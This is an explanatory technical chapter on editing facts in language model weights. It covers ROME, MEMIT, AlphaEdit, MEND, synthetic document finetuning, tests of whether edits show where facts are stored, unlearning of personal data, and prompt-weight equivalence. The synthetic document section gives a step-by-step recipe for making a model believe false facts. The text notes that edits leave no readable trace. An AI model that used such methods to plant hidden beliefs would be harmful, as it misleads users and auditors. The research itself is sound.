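Take a layer with two numbers in each vector, and let W and C both be the identity matrix. The subject's key is k = (0.6, 0.8), so the layer currently returns Wk = (0.6, 0.8). We want it to return v* = (1, 1). Then r = (0.4, 0.2), and since kᵀk = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the formula reduces to ΔW = r kᵀ:

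```
ΔW     = [ 0.24  0.32 ]
         [ 0.12  0.16 ]

W + ΔW = [ 1.24  0.32 ]
         [ 0.12  1.16 ]
```

We can check the result by multiplying the new matrix by k. The first entry is 1.24 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1, and the second is 0.12 × 0.6 + 1.16 × 0.8 = 0.072 + 0.928 = 1, as intended.

The new matrix also acts on every other key. A key k′ receives the change ΔW k′, which is r multiplied by the number

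share(k′) = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

For two other keys in the toy layer, this gives:

| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.184, 0.792) | 96% |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0% |

If Austria's key were similar to Germany's, an edit naming Merz as Germany's chancellor would also push the model toward naming him as Austria's. The neighboring questions in CounterFact test for this, because related subjects such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are likely to have similar keys.

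C reduces the damage where most of the other keys are. Suppose that the layer's keys mostly point along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The key (1, 0) then receives 21% of the change, compared with 60% when C was the identity, and the key (0, 1) receives 110%, up from 80%. The formula reduces the change along directions that many keys share and increases it along directions that few share, so an edit may alter facts about obscure subjects more than the average suggests.

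It can't protect other facts about the same subject. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, put the same subjects into different prompts and found that, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a subject's key stays much the same whatever the rest of the prompt is about. A question about Germany's president therefore produces nearly the same key as one about its chancellor, so nearly the whole change applies to it too. Whether the model still answers "Steinmeier" depends on v*, which has to encode the new chancellor without changing anything else the layer contributes about Germany.

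The "Germany is a" term only partly solves this problem. In one ROME experiment, the edit changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. GPT-2 XL then wrote that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". The ROME paper calls this *essence drift*, in which the subject turns into a different kind of thing.

### Thousands of facts at once

An operator with many corrections could run ROME repeatedly, but each run protects only what C describes, and C gives earlier edits no special protection. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the previous section, answered fewer of the edited questions correctly after 10,000 runs than before the first.

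Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert all the facts together. The keys of the new facts become the columns of a matrix K₁ and their target values the columns of V₁. ROME's strict condition, that the edited key must return exactly v*, becomes one more error to keep small:

minimize ‖ΔW K₀‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ holds the keys of the old knowledge. The first term measures the disturbance to that knowledge and the second how far the new facts are from their targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = R K₁ᵀ, and therefore

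ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ collects the missing parts of all the new facts, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. As with ROME, C₀ comes from a sample of text. Meng and colleagues multiply the average of kkᵀ over that sample by a factor λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old knowledge counts.

Because MEMIT balances two errors, a new fact doesn't fully reach its target. In the toy layer with C₀ as the identity, the edited key gets exactly half the change and returns (0.8, 0.9) instead of (1, 1). For a single fact in general, it gets the share

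q / (1 + q), with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

Weighting the old knowledge a tenth as much raises q from 1 to 10 and the share from 50% to 91%, but it also moves similar keys further.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because earlier work suggested that many small changes are more robust than one large change. The software finds the hidden state at "Germany" that would produce "Merz" as the output of layer 8. It edits layer 3 to cover a sixth of the distance to that state, then runs the model again to see how far the hidden state has moved, so later layers can make up for some of what earlier ones missed. It edits layer 4 to cover a fifth of the remaining distance and continues through layer 8, where the edit covers all of the remaining distance.

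The list of edits can't contain two different objects for the same subject and relation. An operator who wants "Scholz" for 2023 and "Merz" for today would have to write the date into the relation.

### Keeping edits away from saved knowledge

In MEMIT, fitting the new facts better means preserving the old ones less well. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes with ΔW K₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀, so every saved key returns the same value as before. These changes lie in the *null space* of K₀, the directions in which no saved key has a component.

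To find those directions, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ. They break this matrix down into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue, a number that shows how much the saved keys use that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero become the columns of a matrix Û, and P = ÛÛᵀ is the projection that keeps only the unused directions. The update is

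ΔW = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

Here K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. For edits that arrive one after another, the corresponding MEMIT formula is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (K_p K_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + C₀)⁻¹

so the main difference is that P does the work of C₀. P doesn't depend on the edits, which means that an operator can compute it once and reuse it.

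Suppose the toy layer holds one saved fact, with key (0.8, 0.6). Each vector has two numbers, so only one unused direction is left, (0.6, −0.8). The saved key now receives none of the change, compared with 96% under ROME. But the edited key, (0.6, 0.8), has only a small component in the unused direction, so it receives only 7% of the change and the edit fails.

A real layer has thousands of directions, so there is usually more room, but a subject whose key closely resembles many saved keys is still hard to edit this way. *FisherEdit* (2026) objects more generally that strict projections can remove the signal the edit needs along with the interference.

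Fang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit leaves the model's output for preserved knowledge unchanged, but the proof covers only the sampled keys and requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which are rare. In their experiments, they treat any direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused, so each edit can still slightly change the outputs that AlphaEdit is meant to preserve.

### What the 2026 methods change

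Several newer methods keep the same least-squares approach but change how strictly it protects old knowledge. *FisherEdit* replaces the projection with a penalty for changing each weight. The penalty is larger for weights with higher Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to a weight, but even these weights can still change.

In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust the protection to each edit. They start from kᵀC⁻¹k, the denominator in ROME's formula. The smallest disturbance ROME can achieve is ‖r‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k), so an edit disturbs less when kᵀC⁻¹k is large, which happens when the subject's key points in a direction where few other keys do. In the toy layer with 4 and 1 on the diagonal of C, kᵀC⁻¹k is 0.25 for the key (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so the same change causes four times as much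 disturbance for the first key as for the second.

Their method, GEDIT, relaxes the protection for hard edits and tightens it for easy ones. It also completely blocks edits along the directions that account for most (for example, 85%) of the variation among the layer's keys. This still leaves room for edits because the variation is concentrated in relatively few directions. In Llama 3 8B, the top 1% of singular values, which measure how much the keys use each direction, make up over 23% of the total.

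An operator who adds a few corrections every week will generally end up with different weights from one who inserts the same corrections all at once. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) presents an algorithm that, after every step, produces a model identical to one that received all the edits so far in a single batch. With this algorithm, the size of the change to the weights stays constant over time. It grows logarithmically under methods that take earlier edits into account, and linearly under those that ignore them. Because the two models are identical, an auditor could also check the model in use by applying the full list of edits to the original weights in one batch and comparing the results.

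All of these formulas work best when the new answer is a name or another short phrase, because they mostly place the new information at one position, the end of the subject's name. *DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) handles answers several sentences long. It moves along the target text in overlapping windows and computes a separate vector for each. It overlaps the windows more, and gives individual tokens more weight, where the unedited model is uncertain about the next token. Those tokens are also the most likely to carry names and other content. On one dataset of long answers, MEMIT raised Llama 3 8B's BLEU score, which measures phrase overlap with the target text, from 20.1 to 25.0. DynEdit, built on top of MEMIT, raised it to 91.6.

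### Learned editors

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead train a small network to do the editing, a method they call MEND. Ordinary finetuning makes a model more likely to answer "Merz" by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. Finetuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns that one question but gets rewordings or unrelated questions wrong. MEND's network is trained to turn the gradient into a change that also works for rewordings and leaves unrelated answers alone.

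A gradient has as many entries as the matrix, so a network that took it in whole would be enormous. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, for a single position in the text, the gradient is a rank-one matrix δuᵀ. Here u is the layer's input and δ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. The editor network takes only these two vectors and returns altered versions, ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is

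W_new = W − α δ̃ ũᵀ

where α is a step size learned for each layer. The result is again a column times a row, as in ROME, but the two vectors come from training instead of a theory about keys and values.

Each training example for the editor consists of an edit, a reworded version of the edited question and an unrelated question. The loss is

loss = c · (−log P_new(new answer | reworded question)) + KL(P_old ‖ P_new)

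The first term is low if the edited model gives the new answer to the rewording. The second term measures how far the edited model's predictions on the unrelated question differ from the original model's, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The training therefore includes two of the four tests from the first section, generalization and locality. Training the editor takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Each edit then takes about a tenth of a second.

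More recent learned editors turn whole texts into *LoRA* adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, an adapter for W in Llama 3 8B has about 295,000 numbers, compared with the 59 million in W. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that turns a passage into an adapter in a single pass. With the adapter, the model can answer questions about the passage without having it in the prompt. *Internalizer* (2026) builds its adapters from the internal states that a frozen base model produces while reading the text. Most of its network does not depend on the base model, so developers can easily move it to a new one.

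### Training on documents that treat the fact as true

*Synthetic document finetuning* needs neither a theory of storage nor an editor network. The operator has a language model write thousands of documents in which the new fact is true, then trains on them much as developers train a model on text from the web. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following recipe, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

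1. Write a "universe context", a description of several paragraphs of a world in which the fact holds. For the chancellor example, it would cover the election of February 2025, the coalition talks, the vote in parliament on May 6 and what the new government did next.
2. Have a language model propose types of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For each type it then comes up with specific ideas, and for each idea it writes a full document.
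3. Have a model criticize and revise the documents.
4. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train a LoRA adapter on the mixture, 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages, to predict the next token. The tag itself doesn't count toward the loss.

A model trained without the tag and the web pages brought up the new fact when answering unrelated questions. The tag probably helps because the model can associate the topic's sudden frequency with tagged documents, which users never send.

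The universe context can also specify details that a triple leaves out. For example, one of the false facts in the study is that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The description can specify whether this changes the length of a year, so the documents will agree with each other. To compare the method with AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single-sentence edits, because AlphaEdit accepts nothing longer. They also found that training on varied documents generalized better than training on paraphrases of the description.

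This is a lot of text for one fact, but language models now do most of the writing. The LessWrong post *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a project that mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate the documents. Companies use the procedure on commercial models too. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training Claude models on synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The aim was to shape conduct, but the same procedure could be used unchanged for a fact about a chancellor. The experiments with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit described here all used open models.

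### What remains after the edit

Every method in this section turns a readable request into numbers. By default, the operator gets a new weight file or an adapter, neither of which contains a sentence about Merz.

| Method | What the operator supplies | What changes | Readable text, if the operator keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One fact triple and a prompt | One matrix in one layer | The request |
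| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | A list of triples and prompts | One matrix in each of several layers | The list |
| MEND | A question and its new answer | Matrices in several layers | The question and answer |
| SHINE, Internalizer | A text | An adapter | The text |
| Synthetic document finetuning | A description of a world | An adapter | The description and the documents |

Someone who sees only the toy layer's new matrix, with entries 1.24, 0.32, 0.12 and 1.16, can't tell whether an edit or ordinary training produced those numbers. In a real layer, a ROME edit shifts nearly all of the 59 million entries slightly, so no single entry stands out.

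Someone who also has the original matrix can subtract it from the edited matrix to get ΔW. In the toy example, both rows of ΔW, (0.24, 0.32) and (0.12, 0.16), are multiples of the subject's key, (0.6, 0.8). Sun and colleagues use this kind of regularity to identify edited subjects, as a later section describes.

An operator can keep an adapter as a separate file or add its numbers into W. *vSFT* (2026) points out that, with a learned editor that reads text, people can instead store and revise adapters as natural language and turn them into weights only when needed. The text would then be the master copy, and anyone with access to it could read what the operator meant to change. A reader would still have to check that the adapter changes the model as the text describes, because the model computes with the adapter's numbers, not with the text.

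## Whether a successful weight edit shows where a fact is stored

ROME changes one matrix in one layer, and the model answers "Friedrich Merz" instead of "Olaf Scholz". It is tempting to conclude that this layer held the old answer. The argument goes like this:

1. Causal tracing, the method that ROME's developers used to choose a layer, shows that MLP layers in a certain part of the network matter most for recalling facts.
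2. Changing the weights of a layer in that part changes the model's answer.
3. So the model stored the fact there.

The conclusion also depends on the premise, usually unstated, that an edit works only, or at least best, where the model stores the fact. Researchers can test this premise by checking whether edits succeed more often in layers where tracing finds the fact than in layers where it doesn't.

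### Causal tracing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three kinds of run:

1. **Intact.** The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The software saves the vectors that the model computes at every token and layer.
2. **Damaged.** The software adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
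3. **Restored.** The software repeats the damaged run, but at one token and one layer it puts back the vector from the intact run. The rest of the network then continues as usual. It does this for every combination of token and layer.

The tracing effect at a given place is the probability that the restoration brings back:

effect = p(Seattle | damaged, one vector restored) − p(Seattle | damaged)

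To compare facts, Hase and colleagues divide this effect by the total loss in probability, here 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499, or 54% of the loss.

The method is coarser than this description suggests, because the software restores several neighboring layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example, five in most of the experiments below). It also measures vectors that the model computes while reading, whereas ROME changes weights. A large effect means that the information passes through the restored location on its way to the answer.

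### Editing where tracing finds nothing

The ROME paper had compared tracing with edit success only as averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the model's 28 layers, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

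score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some in the first three layers and others in layers 16 to 20. The edits still worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts that tracing located in that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers.

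Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that almost every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar when they scored reworded and neighboring questions instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset.

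They then changed the editing task to bring it closer to what tracing measures. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | What the edit should achieve |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is damaged |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
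| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though the subject is damaged |

They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of finetuning. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with finetuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing uses the same damaged input as tracing, and nobody needs such an edit in practice. Tracing was no real help with fact erasure, where we might expect the location to matter most.

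ROME's search for v* helps explain these results, because it starts from whichever layer the operator picks and doesn't require locating where "Scholz" is stored. A successful search shows that later layers can use a new name inserted at that point. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the contributions of five or ten others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a difficulty with this hypothesis, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it.

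### The best possible edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set up a case in which the evidence for a location looked excellent but proved unreliable. They targeted truthfulness in general rather than a single fact, and edited the outputs of attention heads instead of MLP weights. They used Alpaca-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

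To find a location, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads whose classifiers did best. They then used an existing method to add a fixed vector, pointing from false answers toward true ones, to those heads' outputs, and the model's answers improved. The same treatment at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Over 16 random draws, the difference between the chosen heads and the random ones was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

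However, the fixed vector and the classifier both come from the same head outputs. A head with a poor classifier will probably also get a poor vector, so a fair comparison should use the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch looked for that edit by training a rank-one update, restricted to the chosen heads, to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as the same training without the restriction. At 16 random heads, it often worked just as well. When they tried 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five had a classifier with high accuracy.

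Truthfulness is probably more spread out in a model than the name of a chancellor, so the numbers don't carry over to single facts, but the lesson about method does. An edit that works at one place is evidence about that place only if an equally well-optimized edit fails elsewhere. Wang and Veitch add that anyone who wants to monitor a model by watching a few heads needs to show that only those heads can produce the behavior, or at least that it can't occur without them.

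### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have looked for facts in units much smaller than a layer, called *knowledge neurons*. Each is a single entry of the vector k from the previous section. The researchers score each entry by how much it contributes to the correct answer, then suppress or amplify the top entries. If suppressing them makes the model less likely to give the answer, or amplifying them makes it more likely, the researchers take the fact to be located there.

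Wang and Veitch cite an argument that this account is too simple. The same search traces grammar to equally few neurons, including one that responds to "these" and "those" but not to "this" and "that". Suppressing the grammar neurons clearly shifted the model's probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of its choices. Suppressing the plural neuron also made the model less likely to produce "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to appear together, which is less than we would normally call knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) also notes that in earlier experiments, such searches picked largely the same neurons for different memorized texts, so those neurons can't be where any one of the texts is stored.

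### Represented, used and editable

The statement "the fact about Scholz is in layer 6" can mean at least three different things:

- The layer *represents* the fact. A classifier can read "Scholz" from the layer's output at the word "Germany".
- The model *uses* the layer to recall the fact. Damaging or restoring the layer's output changes whether the model answers "Scholz".
- The layer is *editable* for the fact. A change to its weights can make the model answer "Merz" and leave other answers alone.

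Separate experiments are needed to show that a fact can be read from a layer, that the model uses it there, and that it can be edited there. A classifier may read information that the model never uses, whereas causal tracing gives evidence about use. A successful ROME edit is evidence that a layer is a good place to insert "Merz", but that layer may not have supplied "Scholz". Saying that the model stored the fact in layer 6 is a stronger claim than any of these three, because it means that this layer's weights supply the answer and that the model couldn't have got it from other weights.

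Models seem to have more than one source for many facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested 2,000 CounterFact prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The study first looked for the earliest layer after which the model no longer has to process the subject's name, here Merkel's, to give the answer, "German". This layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

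They then tested which of the earlier layers the model needs. They let only some layers process Merkel's name and fed the others vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it can do without the layers that received the Gates vectors. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In Llama, 33% of the sets of layers skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found a different set of layers that led to the right answer, usually deeper in the network.

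Hochman and colleagues use this to explain Hase and colleagues' results. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step that recall depends on, whether or not the knowledge comes from that step. They don't know whether models normally use the alternative routes, because the experiment forced the models to use them.

### In defense of locating facts

Causal tracing may still describe the flow of information correctly. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others. So tracing was useful for choosing which token to edit at, though not which layer.

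Other methods of locating a fact may also be better for choosing which layers to edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that causal tracing favors the parts of the network that turn a recalled fact into an output, because it measures only the effect on the final answer. They looked instead for the layers that add the fact to the hidden state. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained classifiers on the hidden states after every layer and selected the layers in which the correct sport quickly became readable. They then assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by finetuning only the MLPs in those layers.

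The edits in the lookup layers held up better than edits in the places that causal tracing selected. When the question changed to multiple choice, models with these edits gave the new answer over 40% more often than models with edits placed by any other method. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers came back after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits in the lookup layers. Classifiers could also still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits placed by causal tracing.

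This is evidence that location can matter for how thorough an edit is, even when it hardly affects whether the edited model gives the new answer. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of fact, with three possible answers. The retraining test was uninformative on CounterFact because the forgotten facts didn't come back under any method. Guo and colleagues also confirm part of the criticism, since edits based on causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than finetuning the whole model.

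### Removing a fact

Location could matter more for removing a fact than for inserting one. To insert "Merz", an operator only has to write the name somewhere that later layers will read it. To remove a private email address, the operator has to change every set of weights that can produce it. The fact erasure test by Hase and colleagues doesn't settle this because it measured only how unlikely the old answer became, not whether someone could recover it.

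Nobody knows where an ordinary model actually stores a fact. As Boglioni and colleagues point out, comparing two search methods shows only whether they agree. Two groups avoided this problem by planting information in weights they chose.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B part of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, changing only a random 10% of the columns in the MLP output matrices. They then tried to remove this information by changing either the same columns or a different random 10%. If location matters, changing the same columns should remove the information with less damage to the model's other knowledge. Across four removal methods, they found no significant difference on either model (all p-values were above 0.3). Either choice of columns could bring the MLP outputs about equally close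 to those of a model that had never learned the material.

Boglioni and colleagues planted personal data about invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing removal methods, including AlphaEdit, and scored how well each method's changes singled out the weights that held the data, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A fourth method, given the true location, scored 0.915.

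They then trained the models on other people's personal data to see whether the removed addresses would reappear in their output. The method that used the addresses' known location in the weights leaked the fewest. AlphaEdit and one other method leaked large parts of what they had supposedly removed. But for phone and driver's license numbers, the best method without the location resisted the attack as well as the one that used it.

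The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Lee and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they varied only the location and kept the removal method fixed, but they didn't try to recover the information. Boglioni and colleagues did try to recover it, but their informed method also used a different training objective from the other three, so the location may not explain the whole difference. In both studies, the weights were scattered across the network, so neither shows whether it matters which *layer* an operator changes.

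Two other papers suggest that it does. *QR-Erase* (2026) reports that restricting removal to selected layers consistently improved the balance between forgetting the target and keeping other abilities. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), changes in deep layers failed to erase knowledge across languages, while changes in shallow layers damaged the model's multilingual abilities. An operator who checks a removal only in English could miss knowledge that remains in other languages. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that tests of removal should examine a model's parameters as well as its behavior.

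### What a provider can claim

Suppose a provider announces that it found the outdated fact about the German chancellor in its model and corrected it. The test results can support the claim that it corrected the fact, but a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored, so the claim to have found it needs separate evidence. The table lists some claims a provider might make and the evidence each would need.

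| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model now answers "Merz". | Answers before and after the edit, including to reworded questions |
| We changed only these matrices. | A comparison of the two weight files |
| The model uses this layer to recall the chancellor. | Damaging or restoring the layer's output changes the answer, and doing the same at other layers has less effect |
| The model stored the old answer in these weights. | Disabling them stops the recall however the question is asked, and disabling an equal number of other weights doesn't |
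| A person's email address is gone from the model. | Other question formats, other languages and retraining on related data all fail to bring it back |

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) gives an example of good evidence for the fourth claim. It studies a model with an addressable memory made up of separate units called experts. Suppressing the expert that handled a fact cut recall of that fact to 0.169 on average. Recall stayed at 1.000 when a wrong expert was suppressed and at 0.988 when random ones were, so the fact depended on that one expert. The evidence from Llama and Qwen suggests that most facts in ordinary transformers wouldn't pass such a test at the level of a single layer.

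In the chancellor example, the provider loses little by dropping the word "found", because users only need the right name. But whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped giving it matters a lot to someone who has asked the provider to delete an email address. The experiments on this used open models with at most 9 billion parameters. With a larger closed model, only the provider can run the tests that involve weights or internal states, unless it gives someone else access.

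## When a prompt and a weight change do the same computation

A prompt changes an MLP layer's output by changing the layer's input, while a weight edit does so by changing the layer's matrices. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for one transformer block and one token, any part of the prompt has exactly the same effect as a rank-one change to the MLP weights plus a change to one vector.

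### The formula

Take the last token of "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" Let z be the vector that enters the MLP layer there when the model reads only the question, and z_C the vector when the sentence about Merz comes first. In this section, W stands for the layer's *first* matrix, which the section on weight editing called W_in. With the sentence in the prompt, the layer computes Wz_C. We want a matrix that gives the same result for z, and the following change produces one:

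ΔW = W(z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

To check it, we multiply the new matrix by z and use zᵀz = ‖z‖²:

(W + ΔW) z = Wz + W(z_C − z) · (zᵀz / ‖z‖²)

= Wz + Wz_C − Wz = Wz_C

Other matrices would also pass this check, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries of them all, and that it has no effect on inputs at right angles to z.

The toy layer from the section on weight editing shows how close this is to ROME. Let W be the identity matrix, z = (0.6, 0.8) and z_C = (1, 1). Then W(z_C − z) = (0.4, 0.2) and ‖z‖² = 1, so

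```
ΔW = [ 0.24  0.32 ]
     [ 0.12  0.16 ]
```

This is the same matrix as in the toy ROME edit, but ROME finds the target by gradient descent, while here the attention layer computes it from the sentence. ROME also uses the matrix C to limit the edit's effect on other keys, which made no difference in the toy layer because C was the identity.

The example covers only the matrix step. A block also adds the MLP layer's output to the hidden state, which the sentence has changed too. If v and v_C are the hidden states before the MLP layer, without and with the sentence, the block's output is still missing v_C − v. Many older transformers add a fixed vector, called a bias, at the end of the MLP layer, and Dherin and colleagues add the missing difference to that bias.

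### From one block to a whole model

Llama, Gemma and many other current models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) shows that in Llama the difference can go into the second MLP matrix instead, the one that ROME edits. If k is the vector that enters this matrix, the change is (v_C − v) kᵀ / ‖k‖², which is ROME's formula with C set to the identity. Gemma normalizes the output of that matrix and multiplies each entry by a learned scale, so in Gemma the change goes into those scales.

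The extension to all layers starts at the first block. The token enters that block as the same vector whether or not the sentence is in the prompt. Once we change the block so that its output matches the run with the sentence, the second block also receives the same input in both cases, and we can repeat the step. Goldwaser and colleagues show that the argument covers most common designs, including Mistral, Qwen and GPT-J. It fails if a model normalizes the MLP output and then applies a fixed scale, because the output vector's length is then too limited to make up an arbitrary difference. They know of no real model built that way.

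They tested the result on Gemma 3 1B with five prompts for short pieces of writing, such as a weather forecast for Mars by an annoyed robot. One copy of the model generated text normally. For a second copy, the software computed new weights before every token that incorporated the prompt and the text so far. If the second copy chose a different token, the software recorded the mismatch and continued with the first copy's choice.

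With 32-bit numbers, the two copies chose the same token every time, and their probabilities were almost identical. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deployed models, they agreed on only 87.5% of tokens. The mismatches came from computing the change to the scales, which requires dividing by the entries of the MLP output, some of which are close to zero. Putting most of the correction into the second matrix restored full agreement. The two copies of Falcon-7B, which doesn't normalize the MLP output, agreed on every token even in bfloat16.

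### A new change for every token

These weight changes can't serve as a lasting edit. Both z and z_C depend on the token and on everything before it, so a change that makes the model write "Friedrich" is wrong for the next token, "Merz". In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) derived the result for every position, independently of Goldwaser and colleagues, and their formula also gives each position its own update. Keeping the toy matrix in place would also change the output for tokens with similar vectors, even where the sentence about Merz is irrelevant. To find the right change for such a token, we would have to run the model with the sentence in the prompt, and that run would already give us the output we wanted the change to produce.

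Dherin and colleagues call the weight updates *implicit* because the hardware never performs them. They suggest that editing methods like ROME act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its prompt. The algebra alone is weak support for this, because a rank-one matrix is just the smallest change that sends one given vector to another, and the theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. They found better support when they finetuned a small transformer on the same examples that it otherwise received in its prompt. The finetuning updates and the implicit ones pointed in similar directions, but the task was fitting lines to numbers, not recalling facts. Goldwaser and colleagues are more cautious, and note that the equivalence doesn't prove that a transformer carries out such a learning procedure.

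The equivalence also doesn't show where the model stores "Scholz". Goldwaser and colleagues spread the change over all layers, but in theory changing only the last layer could reproduce the effect of the entire prompt, although this causes numerical problems in practice. This fits the earlier finding that an edit can succeed in many layers.

### One patch for many questions

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single change that works for many tokens. They run the model on a set of examples with and without the instruction, and record the input aᵢ without it and the difference dᵢ that the instruction makes. They then choose the matrix M that comes closest to making up all the differences:

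minimize Σ ‖M aᵢ − W dᵢ‖²

The solution is

M = (Σ W dᵢ aᵢᵀ) (Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ)⁻¹

if the inverse exists. They call M a *thought matrix*, and add the average of the dᵢ as a vector. The formula has the same form as MEMIT's without C₀, the term that protects old knowledge. An optional penalty on large entries of M is the only restraint.

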